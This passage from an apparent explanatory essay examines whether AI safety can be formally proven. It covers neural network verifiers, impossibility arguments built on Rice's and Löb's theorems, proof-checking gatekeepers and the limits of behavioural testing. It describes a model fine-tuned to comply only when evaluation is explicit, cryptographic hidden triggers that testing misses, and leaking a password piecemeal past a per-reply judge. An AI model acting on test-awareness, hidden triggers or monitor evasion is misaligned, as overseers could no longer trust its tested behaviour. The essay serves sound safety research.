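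A verifier's answer can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 verifiers in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network computes with rounded numbers, so a property proved by only a narrow margin might fail when the network runs. A long-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require verifiers to supply proofs that others can check.

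### Language models

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) bounded the behaviour of GPT-2 small when the numbers that represent its input words change slightly. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and they know of no earlier end-to-end verification at this size. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample.

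These results are weaker than they may seem. The changes considered were typically only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other prompt. The bounds across several layers also rely on an error estimated from random samples and multiplied by a safety factor. There were no counterexamples in 450 tests, but this kind of estimate doesn't prove that the bounds always hold.

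*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) obtained sound bounds for much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by addressing a narrower question: how likely is the response to a single prompt to pass a given test? The verifier explores possible responses one token at a time, always extending the most probable unfinished one. If it has found passing responses with a total probability of 70% and failing ones with 20%, the true chance of passing is between 70% and 80%. The verifier needs only the model's next-token probabilities, so a larger model makes each step slower but doesn't loosen the bounds.

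The result does not cover other prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues extended it by verifying randomly chosen prompts, which gives a statistical bound for the distribution the prompts came from. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their tests were risky for every model and task, meaning the chance of an acceptable response was below a chosen threshold.

A 70-billion-parameter model is about 500 times the size of VGG16 and almost a million times the size of the competition's vision transformers. No verifier discussed here can prove a property of such a model for all prompts of ordinary length.

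### Which barrier comes first?

None of the barriers prevents verification of the ACAS Xu networks. They have five inputs, engineers can write the required properties as inequalities, and verifiers now prove or disprove all of these properties within minutes.

The first barrier to verifying a deployed language model is the lack of a formal property to check. A verifier needs an exact definition of the forbidden outputs, and Wadhwa and colleagues write that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification". They use substitutes such as a string match, a program that scans code for security flaws, or another model acting as a judge. A proof then shows only that responses pass the substitute test.

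The inputs can be just as hard to specify. One set of competition problems concerns a small classifier that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, however they phrase it. Since nobody can list every paraphrase, the designers generated some, used a language model to convert them to points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box that contains them. The verifier then checks every point in the box. Across this set and a similar one about medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and some paraphrases may fall outside the box, where a proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the points.

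Some properties of language models are easy to state, such as never printing a particular password, but take too long to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and current bounds on the model's outputs are too loose to cover many prompts at once. The question is still decidable, because the prompts, the responses and the precision of the arithmetic all have fixed limits. Undecidability would become an obstacle only if the model could use unlimited memory, or if the property depended on an unbounded future outside the model.

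## Do these theorems rule out a proof that an AI system is safe?

Several papers conclude from Rice's theorem that nobody can ever verify an advanced AI system. They are usually concerned with alignment, which means that a system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. The argument goes as follows:

1. An advanced AI system can carry out any computation that a computer can.
2. Whether a system is aligned depends on its behaviour, and some programs are aligned while others are not.
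3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a property of this kind.
4. Therefore, nobody can prove that an advanced AI system is aligned.

The first three steps support only the weaker conclusion that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into aligned and misaligned ones. Step 4 is about one system, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about any particular program. For example, suppose a program runs whatever code its user types in, but removes everything except digits from the output. It can carry out any computation, as step 1 requires. Never printing a letter is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, as step 2 requires. Yet we can prove in one line that this program never prints a letter, because it removes every letter from the output.

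### What the published arguments establish

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit. It proves that no algorithm can certify all such systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably", meaning without mistakes, without missing any safe system, and in a reasonable time.

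Gumbau Mezquita argues that these limits still apply even though real hardware is finite, citing a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No algorithm can list all the statements of basic logic that are true in every finite structure, so no algorithm can certify every safety property across all possible sizes of hardware. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed finite system, though the search may take far too long. A single statement about all finite sizes can also have a short proof. For example, one can prove that every finite queue has somebody at the front by adding people one at a time, even though an infinite queue might have no front. A proof about a particular design could cover every size of memory in the same way.

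*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five arguments that safe, highly capable AI is unattainable. One of them turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. Verifying safety is therefore coNP-complete. Neural network verifiers face the same worst-case hardness when they confirm a property, yet they still settle thousands of questions.

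Yao's other arguments rely on stronger assumptions. One of these arguments is based on the number of possible policies. There are 65,536 policies that turn four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, so if only one is safe, a random choice has a 1 in 65,536 chance of picking it. The arithmetic is correct, but developers don't choose policies at random, and most safety requirements allow more than one behaviour.

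Another argument, by Yao, is that safe ReLU networks have zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, so training would almost never find one. The proof assumes that a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. That assumption fails for a network that outputs ReLU(w·x), with x between 0 and 1, and must keep its output below 1. Every weight w between −0.5 and 0.5 is safe, and so are all the weights close to it. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) were safe, meaning that their hazard probability was below the chosen limit of 1%.

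Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results and record which have proofs. They mark as unproven the claim that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. They say a proof that AI is uncontrollable holds only "under degenerate conditions". They conclude that 100% guarantees of safety are unattainable but probabilistic ones are possible.

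They give two reasons for ruling out complete guarantees. The first is the limits of deduction, which has the same gap as step 4. The second is that we don't know the axioms of the physical world. This is a better objection, because a proof about a machine is really about a mathematical model of it.

Probabilistic guarantees may also be too weak for systems that act very often. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second, with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic error in each, would fail about once every 11.6 days.

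Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and argue from Gödel's theorem and the halting problem that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. They propose letting diverse AI agents keep one another in check. But the lack of a general method for deciding whether a system is aligned doesn't imply that any system is misaligned. Gumbau Mezquita makes this distinction explicitly and does not conclude that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

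### Choosing systems that have proofs

Developers can build an AI system from parts with proven properties instead of starting with an arbitrary program and asking whether it is aligned. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a finite set of such parts and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This produces infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it has the properties.

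In one design by Melo and colleagues, a program called the judge checks an AI model's input and output. If it rejects the output, the system instead gives a standard reply that the judge accepts. Every reply the system gives has therefore passed the judge, whatever the model does internally. The proof requires both the model and the judge to halt. A language model halts if its replies have a length limit, but an agent that calls the model in a loop might run forever, so the design also requires a limit on the loop.

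The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Their basic judge also checks only one output at a time. If it blocks any reply that contains a particular eight-character password, the model could still reveal the password one character at a time over eight replies. A judge that checked the whole conversation could prevent this, but only if its designers had anticipated it.

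A system that is certain to halt can still be impractical to check. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but at a billion steps per second, that would take about 38 million years. They also suggest a reward that falls as the system keeps running, so that continuing eventually loses more reward than it can gain. This guarantees halting only if somebody proves that the system maximises the reward, whereas a counter that switches the system off needs no such proof.

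Gumbau Mezquita objects that requiring systems to halt moves the difficulty rather than removing it, because no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. But Melo and colleagues don't need such an algorithm, because they want a proof only for the systems they build.

A more serious problem is that developers don't build today's most capable systems this way. Training adjusts billions of weights to improve performance, not to make a proof easier. Current verifiers also can't cover all the prompts a large language model might receive. Developers who insisted on a full proof might have to give up much of what these models can do.

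Capable systems may also make the worst case more likely. Pérez-Acle found that short tests caught nearly all unsafe programs when the programs were random, but failed against programs written to defeat them. Yao argues that advanced AI will be more like the second kind, because a system with the wrong goals would search for the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail.

Cryptography is one way to hide such a situation. A program could store a 256-bit fingerprint of a secret message and do something forbidden only when it receives a message with that fingerprint. Finding such a message by trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, so testing would almost certainly miss it. Yao uses a similar construction to argue that an alignment method that preserves a system's capabilities can leave a trap as hard to detect as the cryptography is to break.

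A gatekeeper that rejects every program without a proof of safety can still keep such a trap out. It doesn't have to find the trap, because a program that contains one has no valid proof. As long as the proof checker works and the safety rule covers the harm in question, a hostile author can't get an unsafe program accepted, though they can cause the gatekeeper to reject more programs.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

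A proof about one program doesn't automatically cover the next version. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that rewrites any given program. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether rewriting changes its safety.

The paper draws two further conclusions that don't follow from the theorem, as a small example shows. The first is that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the next rewrite. The second is that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can be permanently certified.

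Suppose a program is safe if it answers every whole number with 0 or 1. Each rewrite moves all the answers one place along and puts a new answer at the front. The new answer is 2 if the old list began 0, 1, and otherwise it is 1. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, and it makes the program that answers 0, 1, 1, 1, … unsafe. But if we know that a program is safe now, we can tell whether the next version will be safe by checking the current version's first two answers.

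A system that begins by answering 0 to everything will next answer 1, 0, 0, 0, …, then 1, 1, 0, 0, …, and so on. It changes at every step, but its list of answers never begins 0, 1, and this is enough to prove that no version of it will ever give the answer 2.

Under other rules, the safety of the next version is undecidable. Suppose each rewrite inserts a 2 if any of the old answers was 1. The next version of a safe program is then safe only if all its current answers are 0, and no algorithm can determine this from the code in every case. Whether safety can be certified in advance therefore depends on which changes the system may make. Gumbau Mezquita notes that developers could restrict the system to a small set of permitted changes, though it would lose some ability to improve. They could also halt it after each change until they have checked the new version, which would take time.

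Another proposal is to have one AI system supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor capable of checking an AGI must be an AGI itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and the one at the top is always unchecked. This assumes that the supervisor has to work out the system's full behaviour, but a proof checker only has to go through a proof line by line, and it always finishes. It can also be simple enough for people to inspect, even if the system that wrote the proof is far more capable than they are. The argument is stronger against supervisors that rely on their own judgement, such as the judge in proposals where two AI systems debate each other.

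### Löb's theorem

A system that uses proofs to decide what to do faces a further obstacle when it designs its own successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. They wanted "tiling" agents, which can approve successors like themselves again and again, the way identical tiles repeat in a pattern.

The obstacle is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For any statement p, if T proves "if T proves p, then p is true", then T proves p. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in four steps:

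1. Suppose T proves "if T proves p, then p is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that p is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove p.
3. If T doesn't prove p, adding "p is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. Adding "p is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves p.

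Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it is trying to build a successor that follows the same policy. The successor will take action b only if T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b will be safe, the agent also needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if T already proves that b is safe.

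The agent can't accept the statement for all actions at once, because T would then prove that every action is safe, including deleting the backups. The agent would instead have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find new proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

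Limiting the length of proofs doesn't generally solve the problem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The result can also be useful for getting programs to cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates with another if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though it might seem that neither could cooperate until the other did.

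A similar problem arises in standard logics of knowledge and belief, which researchers use to model agents in game theory and computer science. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several of these logics become inconsistent if agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two alternatives with weaker assumptions about what agents know or believe.

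### Ways to trust a successor

One solution is for each successor to use a weaker formal system than its predecessor. Suppose T₁ is a system T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves about safety is true, T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The chain ends after five successors, and each has a weaker proof system than the one before, although the aim was presumably to make them more capable.

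*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with "assertibility". Roughly, a statement is assertible if the rules of reasoning permit an agent to assert it. This lets an agent accept its successor's conclusions if the successor only thinks and doesn't act. For a system that rewrites itself, this could mean that it must leave some parts of its code unchanged. The problem is much harder if the successor can act, according to the paper.

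Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proofs, doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes weighted by probability. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

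One assumption is that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. No real system does. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace this assumption with estimates that improve through learning. The average error then tends to zero over time, but this doesn't limit the error in any particular decision. An agent that preserves its way of making decisions also isn't necessarily safe, since it could have harmful goals and preserve those too.

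*Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes another alternative to proof, a procedure that estimates quantities and revises its estimates when it receives new arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent such a procedure from trusting itself. But a later argument can overturn any of its estimates, so they don't provide permanent assurance as a proof would.

An agent can also avoid relying on its successor's reasoning. For example, it can pass every command the successor gives through a filter that blocks the deletion of backups. The agent then only has to prove that the filter works and that the successor can't change or bypass it. But the filter has to stay as it is, even if a later version of the system could design a better one.

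### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. Their plan, as Melo and colleagues describe it, includes components with proven safety properties, "provable contracts", and hardware that complies with those contracts.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The proof might establish that harm is impossible within the model, or only that its probability is below a stated limit. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, because the framework needs a proof for each system in use, not a test that works for every possible system.

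The AI that searches for the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, since the proof checker doesn't rely on its judgement.

Until recently, writing proofs was a major obstacle. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof had about 200,000, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude has about 17 million lines, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, which makes it about 85 times as long as the seL4 proof. It is about mathematics, not a deployed AI system, but it shows that AI can now help produce checked proofs on a scale that would once have been impractical.

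Even when proofs take less work to produce, the model and the specification remain the harder parts. Suppose we want to prove that a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second will stop before an obstacle 50 metres away. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it stops in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, and the proof is easy. On ice, where the brakes might slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about braking no longer holds.

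Errors in the model can also matter more than the risk that remains within it. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm in the model to 0.1%, and the true probability could be up to 2 percentage points higher than the model's. The real-world probability of harm is then at most 2.1%. A proof that ruled out harm in the model would lower this bound only to 2%, whereas halving the model's error would lower it to 1.1%.

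Yao makes a more fundamental objection to the specification. People use machine learning for tasks they can't reduce to explicit rules, so they can't expect to write down all the rules for doing those tasks safely either. This is a serious problem for ruling out harms such as manipulation or bad medical advice, which nobody has defined precisely enough for a proof.

But a safety rule can be much simpler than the task. The requirement that a car stop before an obstacle is a simple inequality, even though nobody can write complete rules for driving well. Proofs are therefore most promising where people can state the harm in measurable terms and have a reliable model of what causes it. Even then, somebody has to check that the formal statement means what its writers intended, as Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture showed.

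### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Without a proof, developers usually judge a system by how it behaves in tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers two systems that behave identically in every situation the tests can produce but differently elsewhere. No test result can distinguish them, however much computing power the testers have.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a grid without touching lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but in real use the guardrails are missing half the time. An agent that always avoids the lava can pass every test, but so can one that follows the safe path only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

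The theorem assumes that systems like the second agent are possible. Santos-Grueiro produced one by ordinary fine-tuning of the small language model Llama-3.2-3B. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when a prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

Random tests from real use can still put an upper bound on how often a system fails. If the lava tests had come from real use, each would have had a 50% chance of lacking guardrails. The chance of 20 such tests all having guardrails, and therefore missing the second agent's failure, would have been about one in a million.

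Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in real use. Let I be the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the system's observations give about whether it is in a test. If tests and real use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the limit is 10 percentage points. To lower the limit to 0.1 points, testers would have to make I 10,000 times smaller. Even slight clues can therefore leave room for a significant difference, although the actual difference may be smaller than the limit.

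Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result about systems that change. If the set of test cases at each stage is known in advance, a system can behave correctly on those cases and wrongly on all others. The paper applies this limit to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that such a verifier can examine only finitely many cases. That is true of testers who only observe behaviour, but not of verifiers that read the code. Network verifiers, for example, can prove that a property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in a box without running the network on each one.

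Reading the second lava agent's code would reveal that its route depends on the guardrails. Pérez-Acle's checker has all the code and unlimited time, but no method that works for every program. Santos-Grueiro's testers lack information that more computing power can't supply. Access to a trained network's weights would give them that information, but in a form that is hard to interpret. Santos-Grueiro notes that it is still an open problem to show that particular features inside a model correspond to robust alignment rather than to behaviour that holds only under certain conditions.
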